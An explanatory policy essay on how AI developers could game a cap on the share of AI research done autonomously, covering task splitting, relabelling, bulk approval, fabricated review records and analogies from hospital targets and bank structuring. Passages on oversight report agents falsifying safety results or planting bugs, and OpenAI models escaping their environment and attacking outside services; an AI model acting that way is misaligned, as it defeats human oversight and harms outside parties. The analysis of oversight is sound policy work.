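# How developers could game a cap on the share of AI research done autonomously

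## What would a cap on autonomous AI research limit, and does one exist?

An autonomy cap limits the percentage of a developer's AI research that AI agents may do on their own. An AI agent is a program, built around a large language model, that works towards a goal over many steps, for example by writing code, running it, reading the output and deciding what to try next. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, already use agents in their research. Under a 40% cap, agents could do up to 40% of the work alone, and people would have to direct or check the rest.

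A company could game any cap of this kind by lowering the percentage it reports while its agents do as much work alone as before. It might split tasks, relabel them, approve them in bulk, or move them to another firm or country. As of December 2026, no government appears to have adopted an autonomy cap, though several recent proposals come close.

### What the research consists of

AI research here means the work of making the next model better than the last. IFP, a US think tank that examined the automation of this work in 2026, reports that forecasters usually divide it into two abilities. These are software engineering, which is writing the code that sets up and runs experiments and training runs, and research taste, which is judging which experiments are worth running. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model does badly at geometry because its training data contains too many wrong solutions.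 Coming up with that hypothesis and judging that it is worth a week on expensive chips takes research taste. Writing a filter for the data, training two small models with and without it, and comparing their scores is mostly engineering.

The evidence that agents can do the engineering is stronger than the evidence that they have research taste. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, a test in which a model is given the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Models succeeded roughly 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly saturated the test fifteen months later. IFP finds the evidence on taste less clear, but it cites an open-ended AI safety project on which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers with a similar budget of five to seven days.

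Agents can do any of this with a person closely involved or with nobody involved. Work is autonomous when an agent completes it without a human materially directing or checking it. Work is assisted when AI takes part but a human materially directs or checks the result. Suppose an agent writes the data filter, runs the comparison and adds the filter to the lab's shared code overnight. That work is autonomous if no one looks at it, but assisted if a researcher set up the comparison, read the code and queried a suspicious score. So an autonomy cap would not limit how much AI a lab uses. A lab whose agents write all of its code could honestly report an autonomous share of zero if people materially directed or checked each piece.

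### Why some people want a limit

One worry is that AI progress could feed on itself if agents improve the models that power the next agents, a process known as recursive self-improvement. IFP worries that dangerous capabilities, in hacking or biology for instance, would then arrive sooner and closer together, leaving less time to build defences against each. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave this as a reason for slowing down. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its own successors. The measurements IFP collected are mixed. In Anthropic's benchmarking, its recent Mythos models were on a new, steeper trend, but the independent group Epoch AI saw no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

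The other worry is oversight. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that competition may push companies to hand most of their software research to agents, making it harder for people to notice accidents, misuse or a model pursuing goals its makers never intended. An agent doing this research could falsify the results of a safety experiment or slip a bug into the code that trains the next model. The concern became less hypothetical in July 2026 when, by IFP's account, several unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of their enclosed environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face.

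An autonomy cap addresses the worry about oversight more directly than the worry about speed. It requires humans to direct or check a minimum share of the work, but it slows research only to the extent that human attention is slow or scarce. A lab with enough capable reviewers could meet a 40% cap and move as fast as ever, so someone who mainly fears speed would do better with a different instrument. Most of the people now writing proposals do mainly fear speed, which partly explains why their proposals set numerical limits on other things.

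### The nearest proposals

The closest precedent for an autonomy cap is the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from the March 2024 Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which brings together scientists and governance experts. The newsletter AI Safety in China counted 24 signatories, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. The statement rules out AI systems replicating or upgrading themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance", which includes creating new systems of similar or greater ability. This amounts to a cap of zero on autonomous work of that kind. However, it is a non-binding statement of principle and does not define "approval". Clymer and colleagues noted in 2025 that the criteria for meaningful approval were still unclear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from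 Automated AI Research* (October 2026) offers one possible criterion, that the approver understands the system.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included senior executives, and IFP later counted more than 1,300 signatories. In the central passages, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the signatories warned that AI development could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

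That is a request for the ability to slow down, but it sets no maximum pace. IFP calls the word "pacing" vague and says it could cover many policies. Leicht (2026) wrote more bluntly in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* in November that no one knows what it means or how it would work.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, spent most of a week on the question and published *How to pace the US frontier* in August 2026. The paper's main suggestions concern compute, the processing capacity of a company's chips. For example, a developer would have to use at least 70% of its compute to run existing models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose code and results it publishes, leaving about 5% for making models more capable. The proposal requires publication because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research. A company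 that passed off capabilities work as safety research would have to let its competitors read its discoveries.

As an alternative to those minimums, AI Futures Project suggests that companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would restrict which models they use, but not how much those models do unsupervised. The group also mentions a total ban on using AI for AI research, which would go further than an autonomy cap by forbidding assisted work too.

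The closest match in form is in the same group's later work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed in November that companies disclose how they divide their compute, that independent auditors verify the disclosures, and that companies then shift compute away from capabilities research. In its illustration, that research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%. The paper roughly estimates that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a period of extremely rapid AI-driven progress) by a year. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) defines this kind of cap as a limit on the percentage of compute used for capabilities research.

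This cap limits the percentage of chips used for AI research, regardless of human involvement. A company could satisfy a 15% compute cap while agents did all of the research it still allows by themselves. Under an autonomy cap, a company could use all its chips for capabilities research as long as people directed or checked enough of the work. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) treats activities that need little compute as negligible, which is sensible for a compute cap. Under an autonomy cap, though, a ten-line change to training code might use almost no compute and still be something a regulator wants a human to have read.

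AI Futures Project's August proposals end with a classification of possible pacing rules. It lists the use of AI to automate AI research as a possible target and a percentage maximum as a possible mechanism. Combining the two would produce something very close to an autonomy cap. However, the examples given for that target are weaker models or no models at all, and the proposals don't develop a version based on a share of the work.

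Amodei's September essay proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with other governments. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added principles for legislation, including a speed limit on self-improvement. In a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), Amodei describes a spectrum. At one end, models write code for filtering data, as they have for years. At the other, a model builds its successor, which builds its own, with no human intervention or understanding. To draw a line between them, he proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones.

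Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter version, a 14-day wait that may grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, expects modest effects. His median estimate is that the 60-to-90-day rule would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and that the 14-day wait, if kept up throughout, would delay it by about two weeks. He stresses that the figures for the longer rule are uncertain. The rule as quoted doesn't limit how much the new model does alone once the wait ends.

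### The state of the law

IFP's and Amodei's proposals for US federal legislation take other forms. IFP asks Congress to require transparency about how companies manage the risks of automated AI research, as well as incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Amodei's principles, in the passages that Lifland quotes, would require companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model and admit outside evaluators. They would also let the government block releases, training runs or internal uses that pose an unacceptable risk to the public. An agency could also substantially lengthen the waiting period before a company may use a model for research, but this would not limit how much of the research the model then does alone.

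None of these measures caps the percentage of research done autonomously. IFP's request is also a hint that no federal statute sets a numerical limit on automated research, since a think tank would hardly need to ask Congress for disclosure about it if one did.

In a September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI urged the companies to agree among themselves on a framework for pacing. This is slight, indirect evidence that those laws do not already set the pace, since the lawmakers would have had less reason to ask if they did. However, the letter does not establish what the laws contain.

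No autonomy cap is known to be in force, so nobody has yet been able to observe a company gaming one. Evidence on whether and how companies would do so has to come from what AI developers now measure about their own agents and from how firms in other fields have responded to numerical limits.

### Counting the share

A percentage cap needs a unit for counting research, and research has no natural one. Clymer and colleagues avoided this problem by defining the point at which agents "automate most internal research and engineering" in terms of productivity. A lab reaches that point when giving up its agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. This is a reasonable way to think about dependence on AI, but an inspector could not determine it from a lab's records. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence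 Explosions* (2026), researchers disagreed about whether red lines for autonomous research were a good idea, and even supporters saw difficulties in putting them into practice. One of them said that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it matches the danger that motivated it.

An autonomy cap accepts that trade-off and counts work items. A work item is whatever unit the regulator chooses, such as a task, an experiment or a change to the code. Let A be the number of items that the company records as autonomous in some period, and H the number of all its other recorded items. The counted share is then

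A / (A + H)

and the company complies if this is no higher than the cap.

A fictional lab finishes 1,000 work items in a quarter, all of equal size and importance. Agents complete 600 of them alone, and people properly review the other 400. The counted share is 60%, and the cap is 40%. The lab has two honest ways to comply with the work it already has.

The lab can have people review more of its work. If they materially check 200 of the 600 autonomous items, those items become assisted work, and the autonomous share falls to 400/1,000. The lab keeps all its output, but its reviewers must now handle 600 items instead of 400.

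The lab could also meet the cap by dropping autonomous items without replacing them. It would have to drop more than 200, because each dropped item shrinks the total as well as the autonomous part. Dropping d items leaves an autonomous share of (600 − d)/(1,000 − d), which is at most 0.4 when d is at least 333⅓. The lab would therefore have to drop 334 items, about a third of its output, which leaves 266/666, or just under 40%.

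| | Autonomous (A) | Reviewed (H) | Counted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cap | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Review 200 more items | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| Drop 334 autonomous items | 266 | 400 | 39.9% |

Because the cap applies to a share, it doesn't limit the amount of autonomous work. If the lab hired more people and finished another 500 properly reviewed items, its autonomous share would fall to 600/1,500, or exactly 40%, even though its agents did as much alone as before. The lab would still be complying honestly, because a larger proportion of its work would be under human direction or review.

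A lab's report is honest if the counted share matches the true share, which is the figure the lab would report if it classified every item by what actually happened and did not split, merge or leave out any. The two shares match in each of the cases above. Gaming is any move, legal or not, that lowers the counted share without a matching fall in the true share. For example, if the lab reports 40% while its agents still complete 600 of the original 1,000 items alone, the true share remains 60%, and 200 items that nobody materially directed or checked are missing from the autonomous count.

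## Why might a company meet the number without changing its research?

A regulator would adopt an autonomy cap so that people know what a company's agents are doing. It can't measure that directly, so it counts work items. Substitute measures like this tend to fail once someone has a reason to manipulate them. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

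The American social scientist Donald Campbell reached the idea independently and, according to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), before Goodhart did. In a paper from the 1970s, reprinted as Campbell (2011), he argued that the more a number matters to decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. One of his examples is the clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes that police solve. Officers could raise it by recording complaints only after solving them, or by offering a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries. The researcher Jerome Skolnick believed some of these confessions were false.

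### How the count and the goal come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together. All four could affect an autonomy cap.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a measure equals the goal plus random error, the best scores will tend to include a lucky error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team on height alone. Height helps, but it is not the same as skill. Suppose a regulator held up the ten research teams with the lowest counted shares as models. Some would have low shares because they supervised their agents closely, and others because clerical mistakes had lowered their counts, so the group's true share would probably be higher than its counted share.

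In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range stops holding outside it. If a lab's reviewers have 200 hours a quarter, they can spend half an hour on each of 400 items. Under a very strict cap, they might have to review 900 items, at about 13 minutes each. Reviews that short may catch far less, so a regulator could not assume that 900 reviews provide more than twice the oversight of 400.

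Causal Goodhart arises when the regulator's own action changes the relationship between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of building so many windmills in one area that they alter the wind. Before a cap, a researcher might open an agent's code because something about it worries her, so a record of review is fair evidence that people look at worrying items. Once the regulator requires a minimum share of reviews, the lab can meet it by reviewing whatever is quickest to read. The records are then much weaker evidence that anyone looked at the items that mattered.

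Adversarial Goodhart involves someone whose aims differ from the regulator's. In the standard story, which may not be true, British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. A lab could similarly have its staff approve thousands of trivial items created only to raise the count of reviewed items.

How much damage this does depends partly on how large the errors can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple model in which the measure is the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, in which huge errors are very rare, the law holds only weakly. If huge errors are common enough, a better score goes with a worse result among the very best scores. This could happen with an autonomy cap, because a single work item might contain two weeks of unsupervised research. The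 labs with the lowest counted shares might then include those that packed the most autonomous work into the fewest items.

### Cheating and drift

Only the adversarial mechanism requires anyone to act against the regulator's aims. A company's count can also become wrong as its researchers' habits change. Suppose a researcher reads every line of her agents' code when the cap begins. The agents improve, she finds fewer mistakes, and after six months she is skimming. She still ticks the box marked "reviewed" and honestly believes she reviews everything, so the counted share of autonomous research stays the same even though the true share has risen.

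Auditors found the same mixture of motives in England's National Health Service (NHS), which set waiting-time targets for its hospitals. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes a National Audit Office investigation that found nine NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. In some cases junior staff had followed an established but incorrect procedure, while in others someone appeared to have manipulated the figures deliberately.

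Bevan and Hood sort organisations under targets into four types. "Saints" report their own failings. "Honest triers" don't volunteer failures but don't manipulate the data either. "Reactive gamers" broadly share the government's aims but game the target when they have a reason and an opportunity. "Rational maniacs" reject those aims and manipulate data to hide what they do. A government that sees only that an organisation has met its target can't tell which type it is. Organisations can also change type, since honest ones may learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage. If one lab counts strictly and reports 45% against a 40% cap, while a rival with identical practices counts generously and reports 38%, the strict lab has a good reason to adopt its rival's counting method next quarter.

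A well-known economic model explains why this can happen even when people care about the goal. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Time spent on one task leaves less for the others, so a stronger reward for the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest. According to *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), this work implies that the best contract may include only weak rewards.

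A reviewer with ten hours a week can study 20 items for half an hour each or glance at 100 for six minutes each. Compliance with an autonomy cap would depend on how many items she reviews, not how many faults she finds, so her manager has a reason to prefer that she glance at 100. The unmeasured work can matter a great deal, as it did at a hospital cited by Bevan and Hood. The hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years, and that is probably an underestimate.

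### Three ways to lower a ratio on paper

A company can lower its counted share without changing its research by reclassifying items, changing how many items there are, or moving items outside the perimeter. The perimeter is the set of companies, people, places and computers whose work the rule counts.

A company can reclassify autonomous work through relabelling, where it records the work as assisted, or through bulk approval, where a person signs off items without enough attention to catch a fault and the company counts them as reviewed. It can also change the number of items by merging autonomous tasks into fewer items or splitting reviewed tasks into more. If the rule covers only the company itself or work done within the country, the company can move autonomous work outside the perimeter by sending it to an affiliate, a contractor or another country. The police officers in Campbell's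 example used two of these methods when they left complaints out of the count and reclassified unsolved burglaries as solved.

All three methods can produce the same percentage that an honest company would report, so a regulator that received only the percentage could not tell the difference. The fictional lab, with 600 autonomous items and 400 reviewed ones, gets to 40% whether it relabels 200 autonomous items as reviewed or actually reviews them. It gets to 39.9% whether it sends 334 autonomous items to an affiliate or drops them. Merging its 600 autonomous items into 266 also gives 39.9%.

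### When gaming pays

Suppose a company is one item over the cap. It can have a person review the item properly, at cost r. It can drop the item and lose v, the value of leaving it to an agent working alone. Or it can fake the record at cost g, with a probability p that the regulator detects this and imposes a penalty F. The expected cost of faking is then g + pF, and faking is the cheapest option if

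g + pF < r and g + pF < v.

Take some invented figures. A proper review costs $200 of a researcher's time, the item is worth $1,000, faking the record costs $2, and the regulator detects 1% of fakes. Without a penalty, the company compares $2 with $200. To remove the advantage, the penalty has to satisfy

2 + 0.01F ≥ 200, so F ≥ $19,800.

The penalty would have to reach $19,800, a hundred times the $198 the company saves on each fake. The item's value doesn't affect this figure, because reviewing the item is cheaper than dropping it. If good reviewers were so scarce that a review cost $5,000, dropping the item would be the cheapest honest option, and the penalty would have to reach $99,800.

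The calculation treats each fake separately, which may make deterrence look harder than it is. If a company fakes 200 items and the regulator has an independent 1% chance of catching each, the chance that it catches at least one is about 87%. If a single discovery leads the regulator to recheck everything and penalise all 200, a penalty of about $230 per item would be enough to make faking them unprofitable on average. A regulator that follows up this way can therefore deter a large scheme with much smaller fines, though a company that fakes only a handful of items is still unlikely to be caught.

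The inequality also assumes that whoever decides to fake the record bears the penalty. But a researcher who fakes it to meet a Friday deadline saves two hours now, while the company pays any fine a year later. Drift involves no decision to fake the record, though a large penalty might still reduce it by giving managers a reason to check their own reviewers.

### Would AI agents make faking cheaper?

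AI agents may soon do much of the paperwork that an autonomy cap would require. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect future systems to take over many computer-based compliance tasks, including safety tests, transparency reports and correspondence with regulators. They argue that this will make regulation cheaper, and that some rules could be written to take effect only once AI can largely automate compliance with them. They also say automation cannot remove some burdens, such as mandatory waiting periods and tasks that need human input.

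An autonomy cap is designed to require human input. An agent could summarize a code change, log the reviewer's comments and file the quarterly report, but if it also checked the change, the work would still be autonomous. Automation would therefore reduce the effort of documenting a review more than the effort of doing one. An agent that can write an accurate record of a review can presumably also write a plausible record of one that never took place. O'Keefe and Frazier anticipate that firms might mislead or manipulate compliance software, and they would deny such firms any legal protection that comes with using it, but they do not examine fabricated review records under a cap of this kind.

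Where faking is already cheap, making it cheaper hardly changes the necessary penalty. Cutting the cost of a fake, g, from $2 to nothing raises the penalty from $19,800 to $20,000. The effect is larger if the regulator demands evidence that is expensive to invent, such as detailed comments on each change. A $5,000 penalty is enough if a person has to spend $150 to write a convincing fake, but it has to rise to $19,800 if an agent can produce one for $2. Agents could have a larger effect by making fakes harder to detect. If their fakes were good enough to halve the chance of detection, p, the necessary penalty would double. Regulators could use AI too, so p might rise or fall.

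### Honest substitution, avoidance and fraud

A company that responds to the cap by having people actually review more work is honestly substituting human review for autonomous work. Gaming the cap can be lawful avoidance or fraud.

In lawful avoidance, everything the company tells the regulator is true. If the rule lets a company decide what counts as a task, it can report 50 autonomous experiments as one task. If the rule covers only the company that holds the licence, an affiliate can run the experiments. Bevan and Hood repeat strong allegations that some NHS ambulance trusts did something similar. The trusts had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and some reportedly met the target by moving depots from the countryside to towns. The reported response times were accurate, but rural patients waited longer.

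Fraud requires a false statement, such as a record that a named researcher checked an experiment when she never opened it. Bulk approval may or may not involve one, depending on how the rule defines a review. A qualified person who approves 300 items in an hour may have complied if the rule requires only a sign-off, but those 300 records may be false if it requires her to have examined the work.

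Under the inequality, a penalty that is large and likely enough can deter fraud but not lawful avoidance, which the regulator can't punish even if it easily sees what the company is doing. For lawful avoidance, pF is zero, so the company will avoid the cap whenever rearranging its affairs costs less than both r and v. To prevent this, a regulator would have to change the definition of a task or extend the perimeter.

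### Are targets always gamed?

Bevan and Hood's evidence on gaming comes from the English NHS. From 2001 the government gave NHS organisations public star ratings, based largely on targets, and managers of poor performers risked losing their jobs. Reported performance improved quickly. The proportion of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. This evidence is more limited than the claim in *Professor Christopher Hoods research on results targets cited*, a short University of Oxford news item, which credits Bevan and Hood with finding that management by targets "always creates gaming".

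Some of the improvement was doubtful. Official figures for 2004–05 showed 96% of emergency patients leaving within four hours, but only 77% of patients surveyed reported leaving that quickly. Some hospitals kept patients queuing in ambulances until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. In spot checks of hospital waiting lists, auditors found deliberate misreporting at three of 41 trusts. Across the studies Bevan and Hood cite, the proportion of organisations that gamed their targets ranged from 7% to 33%. They call this a significant minority, but nobody had audited the figures systematically, so they could not estimate the overall rate or how much of the reported improvement was real.

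Propper and colleagues (2010) tested whether waits for planned hospital treatment had really fallen. Scotland had not adopted the English regime, so they compared how waits changed in the two countries between 1997 and 2004. Relative to Scotland, average waits in England fell by 13 days, and waits at the 90th percentile fell by 55 days. English hospitals also admitted 11% more patients for planned treatment. The researchers found no fall in emergency admissions and no increase in death rates. Besley, Bevan and Burchardi (2009), in *Naming & Shaming*, compared England with Wales, where hospitals that missed their targets faced different consequences. According to Propper and colleagues, that comparison also showed that the English targets reduced waits.

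The hospitals did some gaming as well. Patients whom a hospital suspended or removed from its waiting list did not count towards the target. Propper and colleagues found that each quarter, hospitals under heavy pressure from the target (at the 90th percentile) admitted about 400 more patients than hospitals under light pressure (at the 10th), but also removed about 180 more from the list and suspended about 70 more. Some of this may have been better list management. The researchers found no harm from it, but they measured only patients whom hospitals treated, so they would have missed harm to anyone who came off the list and never got treatment.

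A numerical target can produce both a lot of real change and some gaming, often in the same organisation. An autonomy cap might do so too, but the hospitals had some advantages. They could meet the target by treating more patients, and the government gave them extra money while the target was in force. Propper and colleagues also suggest that staff may have worked harder because most people agreed that the waits were too long. Some AI researchers might feel the same about oversight, given how many signed the July letter on pacing. But their employer would have to find and pay for the extra reviewers, and outsiders would find a review harder to verify than a hospital wait. Surveyors could ask patients how long they had waited, but outsiders may be unable to tell whether someone read a code change or only skimmed it.

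## How could splitting or merging tasks lower the counted share?

The counted share depends on how many items a company records, and the company can change that number without changing its research. The fictional lab has 600 autonomous items, 400 reviewed ones and a cap of 40%. If it split 300 of the reviewed items in two and the other 100 in three, it would have 900 reviewed items, and its counted share would fall from 60% to 40% (600/1,500).

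The lab could also merge the autonomous items and leave the reviewed ones alone. Combining 600 autonomous items into 266, mostly in pairs, gives a counted share of 266/666, or just under 40%. In both cases, the agents still do the same work and people still check the same work.

More generally, suppose the lab divides each reviewed item into k parts on average and combines autonomous items in groups of m on average. With A autonomous items and H reviewed ones, the counted share becomes

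(A/m) / (A/m + kH) = A / (A + kmH)

k and m affect the counted share only through their product, which must be at least 2.25 for this lab to meet the cap. The lab could set both to 1.5, which gives 400 autonomous items and 600 reviewed ones. The total would still be 1,000, so a regulator watching for a sudden change in the number of items would not see one. A lab whose agents did 90% of the work alone would need a product of 13.5 to meet the same cap.

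Padding is a cruder way to raise the count. The lab adds 500 trivial tasks, such as fixing spelling in code comments, and has a person check each one. An agent could generate the tasks, so people would only spend time on the checks. At two minutes each, the checks would take about 17 hours, whereas properly reviewing 200 autonomous items for half an hour each would take 100 hours. The checks would be real, and the report might be accurate under a rule that counts every task equally. But if the 500 tasks amount to no more work than ten ordinary items, the share of work done autonomously falls only from 60% to 59.4% (600/1,010).

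| | Autonomous items | Reviewed items | Counted share | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 600 | 400 | 60% | 60% |
| Split the reviewed items | 600 | 900 | 40% | 60% |
| Merge the autonomous items | 266 | 400 | 39.9% | 60% |
| Do some of both | 400 | 600 | 40% | 60% |
| Add 500 trivial checked tasks | 600 | 900 | 40% | about 59%, adjusting for size |

### Cutting up a long run

A regulator might limit how long an agent can work alone, as well as or instead of capping the share. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) suggests such a limit as one of several measures that inspectors inside AI companies could enforce. It does not specify how long the limit should be or what a person would have to do before an agent could continue.

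Suppose the limit is four hours and the lab has an experiment that takes an agent 40. The agent works for four hours, saves its code and notes, and stops. A researcher clicks "continue", and a new run reads the notes and carries on. After ten runs the experiment is finished, and no run has exceeded the limit. Unless the researcher read the notes each time and sometimes changed the plan, the agent has in effect worked alone for 40 hours.

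If the cap counted runs, splitting one autonomous run into ten would by itself raise the lab's counted share, so the lab would want to record each restart as human direction. Suppose the lab has 1,000 items, and all 600 of its autonomous ones are 40-hour runs. Splitting 44 of those runs would remove 44 autonomous items and add 440 recorded as assisted, lowering the counted share from 60% to 556/1,396, or 39.8%. At ten seconds a click, starting the 440 pieces would take a little over an hour.

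A regulator that received only a list of run times could not tell that the ten runs belonged together, but inspectors with the access that Choussat and Khoja propose, including work logs and code repositories, probably could.

### Why research is easy to divide

A researcher who tests whether better training data improves a model's geometry could log the whole test as one item, or log the data filter, the checks on the filter, the two training runs, the comparison and the write-up as six. Both would be fair descriptions of her work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes that a single contribution may contain hundreds of code changes or hundreds of agent runs, so even a lab that needed to change its count by a factor of 13.5 could easily do so.

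The same paper's study of open-source projects counted pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) because they were accessible, although most contributions span several of them. A regulator might choose pull requests for the same reason, but the person submitting a pull request largely decides its size.

Researchers could also merge tasks unintentionally. As agents improve, researchers can give them broader instructions, such as "find out what is wrong with our geometry data and fix it", instead of assigning each step separately. If the fictional lab's agents did the same work in 300 assignments instead of 600, its counted share would fall to 300/700, or 43%. The lab would appear to rely less on autonomous agents even though it was trusting them with broader tasks.

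Intent would be hard to prove, because an honest lab could end up with the same mix of small reviewed items and large autonomous ones as a lab gaming the cap. Engineers like small changes because a colleague can read them properly and a team can easily undo one that breaks something. An agent working alone has no human reader to consider, so its work may arrive in one large piece. Unless the rule fixes the size of an item, neither lab has made a false statement. To punish only the lab gaming the cap, the regulator would need an offence that depends on the lab's purpose.

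### Splitting bank deposits

US law prohibits a similar kind of splitting in banking. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. A customer with $19,800 in cash can avoid a report by depositing $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday. Splitting the deposit to avoid the report is a crime called structuring, even if the customer earned the money honestly. Under the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, it carries up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

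The same two deposits are legal if the customer had another reason for them. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of a manual for US bank examiners, uses a nearly identical example to warn that a bank should not assume structuring from the pattern alone and may need to look at the customer's history.

US tax investigators relied heavily on such patterns, with poor results. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the US tax agency's inspector general (TIGTA), examined a random sample of 306 of the 431 investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which the government had seized assets mainly on suspicion of structuring. To keep the money, the government had to show that the owner had structured transactions, knew that banks must report large ones and meant to prevent a report. But agents usually seized the money first and interviewed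 the owner later.

The auditors obtained records of 229 interviews. In 141 of them, the owner knew about the reporting requirement and admitted deliberately staying under $10,000. In 54, the owner had a reasonable explanation, such as an insurance policy that restricted larger cash transactions. The auditors found that agents had considered or checked the explanation in only 11 of those 54. They also found that 252 of the 278 cases they could classify involved money from legal sources. The tax agency largely stopped pursuing such cases in October 2014, and investigations with civil seizures for structuring fell from 171 in the fiscal year before the change to 22 in the year after.

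These figures show that many people with legally earned money will divide transactions to stay under a threshold, and that a pattern strong enough to justify a seizure can still have an innocent explanation. They don't measure how common structuring is, because investigators chose accounts that looked suspicious.

A regulator enforcing an autonomy cap would face the same problem of proof, but might find better evidence of intent. A shopkeeper can divide her deposits without telling anyone, whereas a lab would have to instruct hundreds of researchers to split one kind of work and merge another, and those instructions might survive in emails or software settings.

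The regulator would be worse off in two other respects. First, a lab would record its own work items, whereas a customer's deposits are recorded by the bank. Second, anyone who finds two $9,900 deposits can add them to get the original $19,800, but research has no common unit like the dollar. An inspector who found six log entries for the geometry test would still have to decide whether they were one item or six.

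### Contracts just below a limit

Public procurement is closer to self-reporting, because the official who wants to avoid a rule often estimates the number that triggers it. In July 2006 the Czech Republic began letting public bodies choose which bidders to invite for contracts below certain values, as long as they invited at least five. *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) found that unusually many contracts then had values just below the new limits. Among the manipulated contracts, the probability that the winner was a firm able to hide its owners tripled.

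In their 2015 draft, *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement*, Palguta and Pertold compare more than 45,000 procurements from before and after the reform. In the narrow band closest to the limit, the number of contracts rose by 156% for construction, 113% for goods and 182% for services. They estimate that officials manipulated the values of about 11% of the contracts awarded under the simplified procedure. They also point out that the cluster stayed at the legal limit as construction prices rose, whereas it should have moved up if the government had just happened to need many building projects of about that size.

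This is good evidence of manipulation but weaker evidence of splitting. Czech officials had to estimate the value of a whole project, even if it involved several contracts, so many of them may have written down a lower figure. Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, tried to distinguish understating from splitting in Colombian data from 2018 to March 2024. They looked for groups of contracts from the same buyer that were similar in type, date, value and duration, which suggested that one purchase had been split. Officials seem to have mostly understated values at the lower of two limits and mostly split contracts at the higher one. Carril (2021), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, found that US federal contracts also bunch at a threshold.

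Some officials in these cases may have wanted to save time or choose a supplier they trusted, and Ivars and Olave Cruz found almost no harm to procurement outcomes around the lower limit. Some labs might likewise think they were only avoiding pointless paperwork. But a regulator should worry about how readily officials adjusted a number they were free to estimate. The Czech bunching for goods and services was already detectable in 2006, the year of the reform.

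The method of detection applies less well to a cap on AI research. Palguta and Pertold had tens of thousands of contracts, each with its own value. If five labs each reported one percentage a quarter, a regulator would have only 20 numbers a year, too few to tell whether a cluster just below the cap came from manipulation or from labs that had honestly aimed there. A time limit on agent runs would be easier to check this way, because a lab might have thousands of runs. If the limit were four hours, an unusual number of runs lasting three hours and 55 minutes would stand out.

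### Adding related items together

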